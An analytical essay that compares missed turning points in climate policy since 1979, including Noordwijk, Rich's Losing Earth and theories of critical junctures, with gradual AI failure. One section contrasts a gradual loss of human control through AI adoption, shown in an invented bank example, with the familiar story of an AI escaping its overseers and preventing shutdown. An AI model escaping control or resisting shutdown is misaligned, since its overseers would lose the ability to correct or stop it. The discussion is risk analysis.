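# Missed turning points in climate policy as a comparison for gradual AI risk

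## Climate policy since 1979 and the idea of a gradual AI failure

Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, which traps heat near the Earth's surface. By 1979 scientists were warning the US government that this would heat the planet, and ministers began negotiating over it in 1989. Emissions have kept growing since. Historians and journalists often name a missed turning point in those decades, a moment when, they say, a different choice would have led to a much better outcome. Their usual candidates are the decade from 1979 to 1989, a ministerial conference at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, the climate treaty of 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997.

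Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) worry about a failure that would build up slowly, as people lose control of important decisions a little at a time. Climate policy is a natural comparison because it is a long and thoroughly recorded case of a slow problem. To test any supposed missed turning point, it helps to ask whether another choice was available, whether it would have changed the outcome, whether people could tell at the time, and whether the chance closed afterwards.

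### The panel and the convention

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate science for governments. The World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather and climate agency, and the UN Environment Programme created it in 1988. Scientists volunteer to review the research in three working groups, which cover the physical climate, the effects of warming and the possible responses. Government delegates then have to accept the conclusions. This rule is demanding, according to the American Institute of Physics' history of climate science, because every participating government must agree. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, two thirds of the parties could make decisions.

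The Reagan administration did much to shape the panel's design. Officials who doubted the danger distrusted independent committees of scientists and wanted governments in charge. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Government* (2026), an account of climate research and politics in Washington, they also welcomed a lengthy process because it would delay demands for action. Officials who took the danger seriously accepted the same process because they expected thorough study to produce recommendations that politicians could not resist. The panel has no power to make any government follow its advice.

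Countries' climate obligations come from the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, a treaty that governments signed in 1992 at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. A framework convention sets a general aim and a way of negotiating, and leaves firmer commitments to later agreements. The best known are the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. Member countries meet almost every year at a Conference of the Parties, or COP. COP31 took place in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026.

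### Chronology

- 1979: JASON, a group of physicists who usually advised the US military, warned that global warming might have serious consequences, and a National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney endorsed the computer models behind such warnings.
- 1983: The US Environmental Protection Agency and the National Academy of Sciences published reports three days apart on much the same science, the agency's anxious in tone and the Academy's on balance reassuring.
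- 1987: Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and some people hoped for a similar treaty on greenhouse gases.
- June 1988: After testifying to the US Senate in a summer of record heat, the NASA scientist James Hansen told reporters that "the evidence is pretty strong that the greenhouse effect is here".
- June 1988: Canada hosted a conference in Toronto, which Warrilow (2017) describes as the first ministerial-level meeting on climate change, and those present called for a 20% cut in global carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, a figure recorded in The Economist's *Why tackling global warming is a challenge without precedent*.
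- 1989: Representatives of 66 nations met at Noordwijk and, after the United States refused to accept a deadline, agreed that industrialised countries should stabilise their emissions "as soon as possible".
- 1992: Governments signed the climate convention in Rio, with a non-binding aim for industrialised countries to bring emissions back to their 1990 level by 2000.
- 1997: Negotiators in Kyoto agreed on limits for industrialised countries and none for developing ones, although the US Senate had voted 95–0 against any treaty of that kind.
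- 2001: The administration of George W. Bush repudiated the Kyoto Protocol.
- 2009: Governments met in Copenhagen to settle what would follow Kyoto's first round of limits and left without a binding treaty.
- 2015: In Paris, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C, with each country choosing its own contribution.
- 2026: UNEP concluded that the opportunity to stay within 1.5 °C without first exceeding it had "been lost", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

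### Stock and flow

Several of these agreements concern yearly emissions, which are a flow, but the climate responds to the stock, the total amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Scientists measure the stock in parts per million (ppm), the number of carbon dioxide molecules in every million molecules of air. It was about 278 ppm in 1750, before industrialisation. The global average for 2025 was 426.8 ppm, or 153% of the 1750 level, according to WMO's *Greenhouse gas levels once again reach record high* (2026).

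The arithmetic that connects the two is short:

stock next year = stock this year + emissions − what land and ocean absorb

One ppm of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere corresponds to about 7.8 billion tonnes. People emitted 42.8 billion tonnes in 2025, which would have raised the concentration by about 5.5 ppm if all of it had stayed in the air. The journalist 潘 (2026) cites a WMO figure showing that the concentration actually rose by 2.8 ppm between 2024 and 2025 (*1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破，厄尔尼诺还将推高全球气温*). Plants, soils and seawater absorbed roughly the other half.

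Even steady emissions raise the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Total carbon dioxide emissions nearly levelled off between 2016 and 2025, growing by only 0.3% a year, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before. The concentration still rose by an average of 2.62 ppm a year.

In a rough projection that assumes land and ocean keep absorbing half of what people emit, countries would add about 70 ppm of carbon dioxide to the air if they held emissions at their 2026 level for 25 years. If they cut emissions in a straight line to half that level over the same period, they would still add a little over 50 ppm, and a straight-line cut to zero would add about 35 ppm. The concentration stops rising only when people emit no more than land and ocean absorb.

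A stabilisation target is a goal of holding yearly emissions at a fixed level by a given date. Both the Noordwijk drafts and the Rio convention contained one. By itself, such a target slows the growth of the stock of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere but does not end it, and any estimate of what a freeze at Noordwijk would have achieved has to account for this. Delay adds to the same stock. UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at current levels raise peak warming by around 0.1 °C, as reported in Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*.

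Harm also arrives long after the emissions that cause it. Carbon dioxide affects the climate for decades or even centuries. The ocean absorbs about 90% of the surplus heat and warms slowly, so the temperature people feel lags behind the amount of gas already in the air. Charney's panel made this point in 1979 when it cautioned against a wait-and-see policy. The American Institute of Physics notes that the Academy's 1983 panel did not take up the point.

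Proof also came late, because natural swings in the weather hide a small warming trend and scientists need years of measurements to separate the two. At the end of the 1970s, most of them expected the warming to become evident around 2000, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change* (2026). In 1990 the IPCC's scientists correctly predicted that they would need another decade before they could confidently attribute the warming to greenhouse gases. The stock of those gases would grow throughout that decade. Anyone who wanted to act early therefore had to ask politicians for costly measures based on a forecast, when the 21st century seemed very far away to them.

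### Emissions and warming in 2026

The Global Carbon Project, an international group of researchers, adds up the world's carbon dioxide emissions every year. Its latest report, *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, published in November, projects that fossil fuels and cement will emit 38.2 billion tonnes in 2026, 0.4% less than in 2025. Deforestation, peat fires and other changes in land use bring the projected total to a record 43.3 billion tonnes.

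Both the small fall in fossil emissions and the record total are uncertain. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range for fossil emissions from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%. The increase in the total comes entirely from land use, which is harder to estimate, and without that increase the total would have dipped to about 42.6 billion tonnes. The war with Iran also contributed to the result by closing the strait of Hormuz, and oil emissions fell by 1.9%. Growth in solar, wind and electric vehicles now offsets about two thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add.

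It is too early to say whether fossil emissions have peaked. Glen Peters of the CICERO climate research centre in Norway said that one year's drop is not a peak unless structural change drives it. It will take several more years to find out. A turning point for the better can evidently be as hard to recognise at the time as a missed one.

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that people had caused 1.37 °C of warming by 2025, relative to the 1850–1900 average, and that this warming was increasing by 0.27 °C a decade. The estimate excludes natural swings, which also affect the measured temperature of a single year. 2026 has a very strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that releases heat from the ocean, and the average for January to September was about 1.47 °C above the same baseline (WMO, *State of the Climate Update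 for COP31*, 2026). The EU's Copernicus climate service puts the chance that the whole year will exceed 1.5 °C at more than 99%.

The Paris limit concerns the long-term average, so one hot year does not break it. But the Global Carbon Project estimates that people can emit only another 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide before warming reaches 1.5 °C, which would take less than four years at the current rate. Countries' present plans are projected to lead to about 2.6 °C of warming.

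### Gradual and sudden AI failure

Gradual AI failure is a loss of human control or influence through many small steps, none of them decisive on its own. In the best-known story of an AI disaster, by contrast, an AI system more capable than its overseers escapes their control and prevents them from switching it off, and soon nobody can reverse what has happened. In an invented example of gradual failure, a bank might let an AI system screen loan applications because it does so cheaply and well, and later let it set the lending criteria too. Competitors do the same to keep up. A regulator then buys a similar system to check on the banks, and the employees who could have done either job without AI retire. Each step is sensible and, taken alone, easy to undo. At the end, people still hold formal authority, but they can no longer understand, correct or do without the systems that make the decisions.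 "Gradual" describes the number of steps more than the time they take, and because AI is advancing quickly, the whole sequence might fit into a few years.

A historian would have little trouble dating a sudden AI takeover. She could ask who switched the system on, what they knew at the time, and who might have stopped them. If a gradual failure has no single deciding event, at what point would she say that people could have chosen otherwise?

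Historians of climate change already face this problem. No single power station or year of emissions caused global warming, and when UNEP explained in 2026 why the world would pass 1.5 °C, it blamed "decades of insufficient climate action". Yet the usual accounts of what went wrong centre on a few meetings. One possible reason is that governments really could have changed course at those meetings. Another is that a conference leaves behind a date, a list of delegates and rejected drafts, which make an alternative easy to picture, while the building of another thousand coal plants leaves no such record.

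The two explanations lead to different advice. If the meetings mattered as much as the accounts suggest, people worried about gradual AI failure should look for similar meetings about AI and prepare for them. If the meetings stand out mainly because they left records, people who wait for an AI equivalent of Noordwijk could overlook the events that actually shift control. In the bank example, those events are purchases, software updates and retirements, which hardly anyone involved would have thought of as decisions about human control.

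## How the missed chances on climate came to be named

Much of the Noordwijk conference's fame as a missed turning point comes from one magazine article. In August 2018 the New York Times Magazine gave a whole issue to Nathaniel Rich's *Losing Earth*, a 30,000-word history of American climate politics from 1979 to 1989. Rich, a journalist and novelist, expanded it into a book, *Losing Earth: A Recent History* (2019). He told Martin Pedersen, in *Nathaniel Rich on Losing Earth, Climate Change and the Shifting Political Argument*, that only a couple of obscure academic papers had dealt with the conference before him.

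### The argument of *Losing Earth*

Rich claims that the world had an excellent opportunity to solve the climate problem in those ten years, and that nothing stood in the way "except ourselves". By 1979, he writes, scientists understood nearly everything about global warming that they understand now. Nobody had yet organised against action. Large oil companies were studying the problem, and prominent Republicans such as Senator John Chafee wanted urgent policy. Diplomats had settled on a global treaty to limit emissions, and the major powers came "within several signatures" of endorsing a binding framework.

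Rich adds that warming could have stayed below 1.5 °C if the world had frozen emissions and then cut them by 20% by 2005. This combines two proposals. The 20% cut came from the Toronto conference, while the Dutch hosts at Noordwijk wanted a freeze at 1990 levels by 2000, as Rich explains later in the article. Even if Noordwijk had completely succeeded, governments would still have had to negotiate the cut on which his 1.5 °C claim depends.

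The best support for "ourselves" is a meeting held in October 1980 at a hotel on the Florida coast. The Pulitzer Center's *"Losing Earth" Full Text Summary* describes how scientists, officials, policy experts and an Exxon researcher had three days to propose a climate policy for the United States. They agreed that warming was real and that its effects would be profound, but not on what might replace coal, oil and gas, how much carbon dioxide would be safe, or even how to word their opening paragraph. Their final statement contained no proposals, and only the moderator signed it. In Nieman Storyboard's *A conversation with Nathaniel Rich on "Losing Earth"*, Rich said he was haunted by this reluctance among people who faced no organised opposition.

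In his epilogue, Rich draws a general theory from the scene. Economists discount the future, meaning they count a cost as smaller the later it falls, and most people do something similar without the arithmetic. Rich cites scholars of the 1970s who doubted for such reasons that democracies, or any international agreement, could deal with climate change. He writes that their theories share the belief that human beings cannot give up present convenience to spare later generations a penalty.

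Rich's method also shaped the story. He began by asking when the familiar story of climate heroes and villains took hold, found that it dated from about 1988, and researched what came before. He compiled a master chronology of the decade's meetings, hearings and papers and interviewed more than a hundred people. He wanted to tell every scene from a character's point of view, so he chose two people who had been present at the main milestones, James Hansen and the environmental lobbyist Rafe Pomerance. That choice makes the story focus even more on meetings and less on the building of coal plants. Rebecca Leber, in Mother Jones (2018), noticed that Rich never asks how a stronger agreement might have changed China's or India's use of fossil fuels.

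### Market ideology

Critics began to reply on the day the article appeared. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2018), in *Musing about Losing Earth*, admitted he had not finished it but said he had a good idea of why people were angry. He thought the claim that the world missed an opportunity in the 1980s would probably have caused little controversy if Rich had not blamed human nature "rather than any actual humans".

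Klein (2018) calls Rich's article "spectacularly wrong in its central thesis" in *Capitalism Killed Our Climate Momentum, Not "Human Nature"*. Naomi Klein, a writer and critic of capitalism, blames neoliberalism, the programme of deregulation and freer markets that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher championed. Governments began to talk seriously about restraining the fossil fuel industry just as that programme was spreading across the world, which she calls "historical bad timing". She was already making this argument in 2014, in a passage reprinted in Daily Kos' *Open thread for night owls* that compares humanity with birds whose lives have fallen out of step with the changing climate.

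Aronoff (2018), in *What the 'New York Times' Climate Blockbuster Missed*, adds that politicians on both sides of the Atlantic were turning against strong regulation and public investment, the obvious remedies for climate change. From 1976, the US Supreme Court loosened the limits on political donations by industry. The number of corporate political action committees, which raise money for candidates, rose from 89 in 1974 to 1,467 by 1982. Aronoff also rejects Rich's use of "we", because outright denial of climate science is uncommon outside the United States. She doubts that the Montreal Protocol could have served as a model, because the modern economy runs on fossil fuels but was never built around the chemicals that destroy ozone.

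Britain does not fit this explanation well. *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, points out that Thatcher's party, the Conservatives, went on supporting environmental policy. Republicans turned against it only after 1990, a decade after Reagan's election. A belief in small government therefore cannot have been enough to cause the missed chance, though it may well have made costly regulation harder to pass. A reviewer for the economics blog Angry Bear complained that "human nature" explains everything and nothing, and found Klein's "capitalism" not much better.

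### Party and industry

Other critics blamed the Republican Party and the fossil fuel industry. Robinson Meyer of The Atlantic, quoted in Common Dreams' *NYT Magazine's #LosingEarth Receives Scathing Reviews From Climate Action Movement*, objected that Rich had let both "off the hook" by telling the story as a tragedy. He also worried that if readers believed nobody powerful had opposed action in the 1980s, they might think action needs only good information and willpower, which would make the task look easier than it is.

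ThinkProgress' *Scientists aren't impressed with New York Times' new story on climate change* collected more specific objections. Benjamin Franta, a physicist who studies the history of climate politics, pointed to *Two Energy Futures*, a 1980 publication in which the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, played down the danger. The sociologist Robert Brulle said Rich had relied on companies' official statements and neglected their political activity. He added that Reagan's appointees at the Interior Department and the Environmental Protection Agency had already made climate a political issue.

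ThinkProgress nevertheless accepted Rich's claim that the coordinated campaign to confuse the public did not begin in earnest until the end of 1989. The climate scientist Michael Mann said the industry had not needed such a campaign before then. His explanation is hard to test against the 1980s alone, because companies would have left much the same record whether they were willing to accept a treaty or saw no treaty worth fighting. Their actions once limits on emissions became a real prospect are better evidence.

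### The Global Climate Coalition

*Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) traces the history of the Global Climate Coalition, the first and largest American business alliance against mandatory limits on emissions. The National Association of Manufacturers founded it in June 1989 with sixteen member organisations. Hansen's testimony the previous summer had alarmed these organisations, and the Montreal Protocol had just shown that governments could force an industry to phase out its products. By June 1991 the coalition had 79 members. Oil and gas organisations made up only about 15% of the membership on average, though one of them, the American Petroleum Institute, represented all the major oil companies. Electric utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries together made up about 45%.

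In July 1989 the coalition released a study which calculated that a 20% cut in emissions by 2000 would raise the cost of power by 20% for industry and 15% for households. Later that month its representatives told Congress that the science was inconclusive and that the United States should not act alone. By the following year they had settled on three themes, which they repeated until Rio: uncertain science, economic harm, and the need to include developing countries.

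In October 1991 the coalition became a formal organisation separate from the manufacturers' association, because only recognised non-profit bodies could take part in the Earth Summit. The day before the IPCC was to present its 1992 assessment, the coalition held a press conference with two well-known critics of climate science. At the summit in Rio it handed out a video on how extra carbon dioxide would help crops grow. It also insisted that developing countries cut emissions at the same time as rich ones, which developing countries would not accept. The US Senate made a similar demand in its 95–0 vote before Kyoto.

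In an interview with Grist, Brulle called the campaign an enormous success. The coalition recorded only $8.3 million in spending from 1994 to 2001, with a peak of just over $2 million in 1997. Rich writes that it spent $13 million on a single advertising campaign against Kyoto, which does not fit those accounts unless members or allied groups paid for the advertisements themselves. Brulle documents what the coalition argued and to whom, but its success is harder to establish because senators from coal and oil states had their own reasons to vote against limits.

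An organised opposition existed five months before Noordwijk, and its representatives had already testified to Congress, so Rich's "nothing except ourselves" is wrong about the conference where his story ends. But Brulle describes the coalition in those years as an informal exchange of information, and neither he nor Rich shows that it determined the American position at Noordwijk. Rich attributes that position to John Sununu, President George H. W. Bush's chief of staff, who had distrusted warnings about the greenhouse effect since 1975. The coalition looks much more important for Rio and Kyoto.

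### Rich's answers

Rich accepted most of what his critics said about the industry. On Democracy Now!'s *Losing Earth*, the day after publication, he agreed that oil companies had understood the science for decades, but said the government had too. He said the well-funded disinformation came later, in the run-up to Rio, and by then the White House "had already checked out". He told Pedersen that "we managed to fail all by ourselves" before the industry took over.

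His explanation of what went wrong in 1989 is less consistent. Asked on Democracy Now! what had changed that year, he said that Bush had taken office and that Sununu had then won an argument inside the administration almost single-handedly. This explanation blames one official, whom a president can replace, and is hard to reconcile with a theory about the whole species. In the comments under Schmidt's post, a reader, Roger Albin, asked whether Americans were "uniquely cognitively impaired", since most of the governments at Noordwijk had been willing to accept a freeze that human beings supposedly cannot plan far enough ahead to accept.

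Sununu told Rich that other leaders wanted to seem to support the policy without making commitments that would cost their countries serious money. How close Noordwijk was to a binding deal depends partly on whether Sununu was right. Rich told Pedersen that the view deserves to be taken seriously, since many of the countries that have tried hardest have missed their own targets. Rich thought the United States would probably have signed without Sununu, but he was unsure that it would have honoured the deal. When Pedersen suggested that signing would still have brought renewable energy forward by twenty years, Rich agreed that "we'd be in much better shape".

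The book gives the industry a larger part. Its publisher says in FSG Work in Progress' *Losing Earth* (2019) that the book covers the birth of climate denial and the companies' coordinated effort to block policy. A reviewer excerpted in Book Marks' *Losing Earth* thought the book ended with a "fire-and-brimstone indictment" of the carbon lobby. Rich kept his claim that the world had had an excellent chance.

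### Doubts that there was a chance

Christopher Caldwell, a conservative journalist, rejected that claim in "From Saving the Earth to Ruling the World", a November 2019 review in the Claremont Review of Books. He wrote that the world "didn't even come into the general neighborhood" of breaking with fossil fuels. He thought Sununu was right and cited the Senate's 95–0 vote as proof.

That vote is weak evidence about 1989 because it took place eight years later, after the coalition's campaign and under a Republican majority. But every Democrat who voted also supported the resolution, so it is hard to blame only one party. Caldwell argues more convincingly that Americans in the 1980s thought of environmental damage as pollution they could see, and that they could see it decreasing. Boston's Charles River, so dirty at the start of the decade that rowers who fell in needed tetanus shots, was becoming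 clean enough to swim in. Few voters were demanding that the government risk the economy over an invisible gas. Rich does show real support among politicians, including 24 senators from both parties who asked Bush in April 1989 to cut American emissions without waiting for a treaty, though signing a letter is much easier politically than voting to make energy more expensive.

Readers friendlier to Rich had doubts too. The science journalist Michelle Nijhuis, whose review is excerpted in Book Marks, thought the book made a strong case for considering what might have been, but she called "excellent chance" an overstatement. Trembath (2020) compared Rich's confidence to nostalgia.

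### The other dates

Leber once asked four leading environmentalists when exactly climate change had become so polarised in the United States, and got four different answers. One of them blamed Al Gore, the Democratic politician who made climate his cause, and another blamed the oil industry's misinformation. Writers who look for the decisive moment disagree just as widely:

- 1965: President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers warned of melting ice and rising seas. Rich recounts the warning but starts his decade later, when people first tried to turn the science into policy. Those who think the oil industry's knowledge is what matters can go back further still. Testimony by the researcher Geoffrey Supran to the Senate Budget Committee (2024) begins in 1959, when the physicist Edward Teller warned the American Petroleum Institute about warming.
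- 1988: In Drexel University's *Exposing the Networks of Climate Action Opposition, It's Not Just Oil…* (2019), Brulle dates the organised opposition from Hansen's testimony and the creation of the IPCC, because these made limits on emissions a real possibility.
- 1992: ThinkProgress treats Rio as the first time the world gathered to address the problem seriously, and so denies that anyone "almost stopped" climate change in the 1980s.
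- 1993: President Bill Clinton proposed an energy tax to help meet the goals agreed at Rio. Rich describes in his epilogue how the American Petroleum Institute put $1.8 million into a campaign by the coalition, and how Democrats from oil and coal states helped Republicans to defeat the tax.
- 1997: A historian in BackStory's *Segment from Revisionist Climate* links the partisan split to Kyoto, when agreement that something had to be done led to an actual treaty. Rich says that nobody has made a serious attempt at a binding global treaty since the Senate's vote that year.
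- 2000: Arvai (2025), in *Why We Fight Over Climate Change*, starts with that year's presidential campaign. Time also considers the issue partisan by then, and notes that Gore lost the state of West Virginia.
- 2009 to 2010: Jaffe (2018) finds leading Republicans and Democrats still in agreement about global warming as late as 2008. Two New York Times reporters, quoted in Media Matters' *Four ways the NY Times has undermined its own climate coverage*, blame political money and Democratic "hubris" under President Barack Obama for the change that followed. The Federalist (2017), a conservative magazine, replies that Republicans had been sceptical all along.

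The date people choose for the missed chance mostly depends on what they blame for it. Someone who blames Sununu will pick 1989, because he had the power to block a deal then. Someone who blames the industry's campaign can think the chance was still open at Noordwijk, and will look for the moment when the campaign first defeated a serious proposal, perhaps in 1993 or 1997. If market ideology was to blame, the chance was already shrinking when Reagan won the 1980 election, four days after the meeting in Florida.

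Rich's appeal to human nature does not identify any particular date as a turning point. If people really are incapable of making sacrifices for later generations, they could not have made them in 1989 either, and the decade contains no missed turning point. His account requires a weakness that explains the failure but could still have been overcome, and he never says what would have overcome it.

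Several of the proposed dates mark when American politicians divided over climate change, which is not necessarily when the chance to act ended. In 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill to limit greenhouse gases, the first time either house of Congress had done so, but the Senate never passed it. The United States thus came closer to a law limiting its emissions twenty years after Noordwijk than it had in the decade when, by Rich's account, nothing stood in the way.

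## What a turning point is, and whether anyone can see one at the time

Writers who call the November 1989 Noordwijk conference a missed turning point rely on knowledge that nobody there had. A reporter at the conference could have written that ministers had failed to agree on a deadline for stabilising emissions, but whether they had missed the best chance of their generation depended on what governments did over the following decades.

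### Danto's ideal chronicler

In the 1960s the philosopher Arthur Danto built an argument on this difference. He imagined an "ideal chronicler" who learns of everything the moment it happens, even in other people's minds, and instantly writes it down. Danto argued that such a record, however complete, would still fall short of history:

1. Some true descriptions of an event refer to later events. "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" is one, because it depends on how long the war lasted. Danto called these narrative sentences.
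2. The chronicler knows everything up to the present and nothing about the future.
3. In 1618 the chronicler therefore cannot write that the Thirty Years War has begun, even with a perfect account of the revolt in Prague that started it.
4. Historians need narrative sentences to explain events and judge their importance. A complete record of the present lacks them, and further facts about the present would not supply them.

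*What did Danto show?*, a recent philosophical paper, accepts this reasoning and discusses a second obstacle, that people may lack the necessary concepts. In 1831 Charles Darwin spent hours searching a Welsh valley for fossils and never noticed the scratched rocks and moraines that glaciers had left all around him, because he was not yet thinking about glaciers. Something similar applies to Noordwijk. In *Losing Earth*, Nathaniel Rich measures the choices of the 1980s against a 1.5 °C limit on warming that governments adopted only in 2015.

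Calling an event a missed turning point also requires a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and no chronicler can record that. A chronicler who kept writing until 2026 would know how much carbon dioxide people emitted after Noordwijk, but not how much they would have emitted if the United States had accepted the deadline.

### Turning points and critical junctures

*Turning points* (2008), an essay on social explanation, suggests defining a turning point as an event, action or choice that profoundly changes the direction of later events. Until then, things might have continued as they were, but afterwards going back is much harder. People often announce turning points that never arrive. When Nguyen van Thieu took office in South Vietnam in 1967, for example, there was talk of a new era, but the old policies continued.

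In *Time Matters* (2001), the sociologist Andrew Abbott defines a turning point as connecting an old course with a new one, so it exists only once the new course has held. Until then, nobody can tell it from a passing fluctuation. Nobody can yet tell, for example, whether the small fall in fossil emissions in 2026 is a turning point.

Noordwijk was not a turning point by Abbott's definition, because the old course continued. It better fits political scientists' concept of a critical juncture, which *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines as a relatively short period with a "substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest". The period has to be short only compared with the process it starts, so a decade can qualify if its effects last a century. The probability has to be higher during the period than before or after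 it.

This definition does not require change. Capoccia and Kelemen criticise scholars, including Abbott, who identify junctures by the change that followed. If leaders seriously considered a change in an uncertain situation and then rejected it, the period was still critical. Capoccia and Kelemen call such cases near misses and warn that ignoring them biases research. For example, someone who studied only the European democracies that collapsed between the world wars would have trouble working out which decisions saved the others.

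They also insist that a juncture is critical for something in particular. A period that transforms a country's political parties may leave its form of government unchanged. Noordwijk could likewise have been critical for the wording of the climate treaty but not for the temperature in 2026, and people writing about the conference easily start with the first claim and end up making the second.

To compare rival junctures, Capoccia and Kelemen propose a score. They intend it as an aid to thinking and do not expect historians to calculate it:

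criticalness = (P₂ − P₁) ÷ (1 − ln P₂) × ln(T₂ ÷ T₁)

P₁ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₂ is its probability afterwards. T₁ is the length of the juncture, T₂ is the time from its end to the outcome, and ln is the natural logarithm. The score is high when a brief period makes an outcome much more likely and leaves it nearly certain.

For a missed turning point, the outcome in the formula is the failure. Suppose, for illustration, that failure to agree on binding limits was 67% likely before Noordwijk and 95% likely afterwards. The formula's probability term is then about 0.27. If failure was already 93% likely beforehand, the term is about 0.02. Rich saw an excellent chance in the 1980s and his critic Christopher Caldwell saw none, so they disagree about P₁, the probability of failure beforehand.

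The concept of a critical juncture does not suit causes that build up slowly. Capoccia and Kelemen argue that such causes make the outcome steadily more probable, without any short period in which choices matter unusually. The accumulated cause may eventually cross a threshold, but they do not count such a tipping point as a critical juncture. Carbon dioxide in the air is a cause of this kind. A tonne emitted in 1989 adds about as much to the stock as a tonne emitted a year earlier or later, so the case for singling out 1989 has to rest on politics. It has to show that governments were briefly open to a different course and then became much less so.

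### The four questions

Anyone who calls Noordwijk a missed turning point, where a different choice would have led to a much better outcome, makes four claims. The first is that governments could have chosen differently. The second, a counterfactual, is that doing so would have led to a much better outcome. The third, suggested by the word "missed", is that people had some way to recognise the chance at the time. The fourth, implied by "turning point", is that the chance did not simply return. If it had, governments could have made the same choice at the next conference and lost only the time in between.

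| Question | What the claim asserts | What remains if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Was another choice available? | Governments could have acted differently | A failure whose causes lie earlier or elsewhere |
| Would it have changed the outcome? | Acting differently would have led to much less harm | A lost gesture |
| Could people tell at the time? | They had good enough evidence to act on | Bad luck |
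| Did the chance close afterwards? | Later action could not achieve the same result | A delay, which may still have been costly |

Each question needs its own evidence. A man who buys a losing lottery ticket could have chosen the winning numbers, they would have made him rich, and his chance closed with the draw. But he could not have known the numbers beforehand, so the answer to the third question is no, and nobody would draw a lesson from his mistake. The rules for judging counterfactuals matter most for the first two questions, while Danto's argument applies directly to the third.

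### Two million diplomatic cables

Danto showed that some descriptions of an event are unavailable at the time. Researchers can still test whether people can guess which events will matter. Risi and Sharma (2019) and three colleagues did so with 1,952,029 cables sent between the US State Department and its posts abroad from 1973 to 1979. Decades later, official historians selected 1,723 of them, or 0.09%, for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the government's published record of its foreign policy. The researchers used this selection as their measure of which cables had proved historically important.

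They then estimated how important each cable had seemed when its author sent it. Two historians chose 22 markings that indicated high or low importance and weighted each one. A "secret" classification raised a cable's score, as did the code word "Cherokee", which meant the president or secretary of state should see it. Labels for routine administration lowered the score.

In a sample with equal numbers of selected and unselected cables, the correlation between this score and the probability of selection was 0.89, where 1 would be perfect. In the full collection, with 1,132 unselected cables for every selected one, it was 0.45. The highest-scoring cables were four percentage points more likely to be selected than the lowest-scoring ones, which is a large difference when the average chance is below a tenth of a percentage point. The diplomats knew something about what would matter, but not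 enough to pick out individual cables reliably.

To approximate the ideal chronicler, the researchers trained a machine-learning model to recognize historic cables. The training data were the markings and subjects of the cables from 1973 to 1978, along with the historians' later selections from them. The researchers tested both methods on the roughly 322,000 cables from 1979, of which historians had selected 168.

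| Cables from 1979 | Importance score | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as historic | 770 | 200 |
| Flagged, and later selected | 17 | 27 |
| Flagged, but not selected | 753 | 173 |
| Selected, but not flagged | 151 | 141 |

The model scored about four times as high on a measure that combines false alarms and misses, but still only 0.14 out of 1. It was more useful as a filter. According to Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019), a version that the researchers tuned to miss less could discard 96% of the cables while keeping 80% of those the historians had chosen.

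The two methods made different mistakes. The importance score's false alarms were mostly secret and often urgent cables, such as reports of sensitive contacts with foreign leaders. The model relied more on subject matter, and its highest-ranked correct pick was a cable about negotiations over Namibian independence. The two methods had only three correct picks in common. Of the model's 173 false alarms, 83 concerned the same subjects as its correct picks, so more than half of its 200 picks were either correct or on the same subject as a correct one.

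The model's misses are harder to excuse. It ranked one of the selected cables near the bottom. That cable was part of a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people, and it had an administrative label and no secrecy classification. Historians now see it as part of an important moment in gay rights history, but in 1979 it looked like a personnel matter. An observer could have predicted its selection only by foreseeing what later historians would care about.

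Risi and Sharma conclude that Danto was substantively correct, but their evidence supports a narrower claim, that picking out historic events at the time is very difficult though not hopeless. Even that claim is uncertain, because cables are only a proxy for events. One negotiation can produce dozens of cables, and editors need only a few. The editors also could not have read all two million, and if secrecy or urgency markings guided their search, the diplomats' judgement would look better than it was. Emily Erikson, a sociologist not involved in the study, told Scientific American that the selection depended on the subjective judgement of a few historians.

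The model is an imperfect stand-in for the ideal chronicler too. It reduced each message to a mixture of up to 500 topics, so a system that understood the text might do considerably better. But it also learned from selections historians made after 1979, which gave it an advantage no diplomat at the time could have had. A modern language model would have an even greater advantage, because its training data describes how the 1970s turned out.

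### Rare events and false alarms

Much of the difficulty is simply that important events are rare. Imagine an observer who follows 100,000 decisions, of which 1 in 1,000 will turn out to matter. She recognises 90% of those that matter and raises a false alarm over 5% of the rest:

- correct alarms: 90% of 100 = 90
- false alarms: 5% of 99,900 = 4,995
- share of alarms that are correct: 90 ÷ 5,085 ≈ 1.8%

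She is an excellent judge by most standards, but more than 98% of her alarms are wrong. If she recognised every important decision, the share of correct alarms would rise only to 2.0%. If she instead cut her false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1%, it would rise to 47%.

The diplomats were more cautious than this observer when they scored cables for importance. They wrongly flagged only about 0.2% of the unselected cables from 1979, but they also flagged only a tenth of the selected ones, so 2.2% of the cables they flagged were correct choices.

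Our observer could do better by looking only where important decisions are common. If one in ten ministerial climate conferences is important, and her other rates stay the same, two thirds of her alarms will be correct. But her 5% false-alarm rate would probably rise, because speakers at most such conferences describe the occasion as historic. She would also miss important decisions made elsewhere.

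### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

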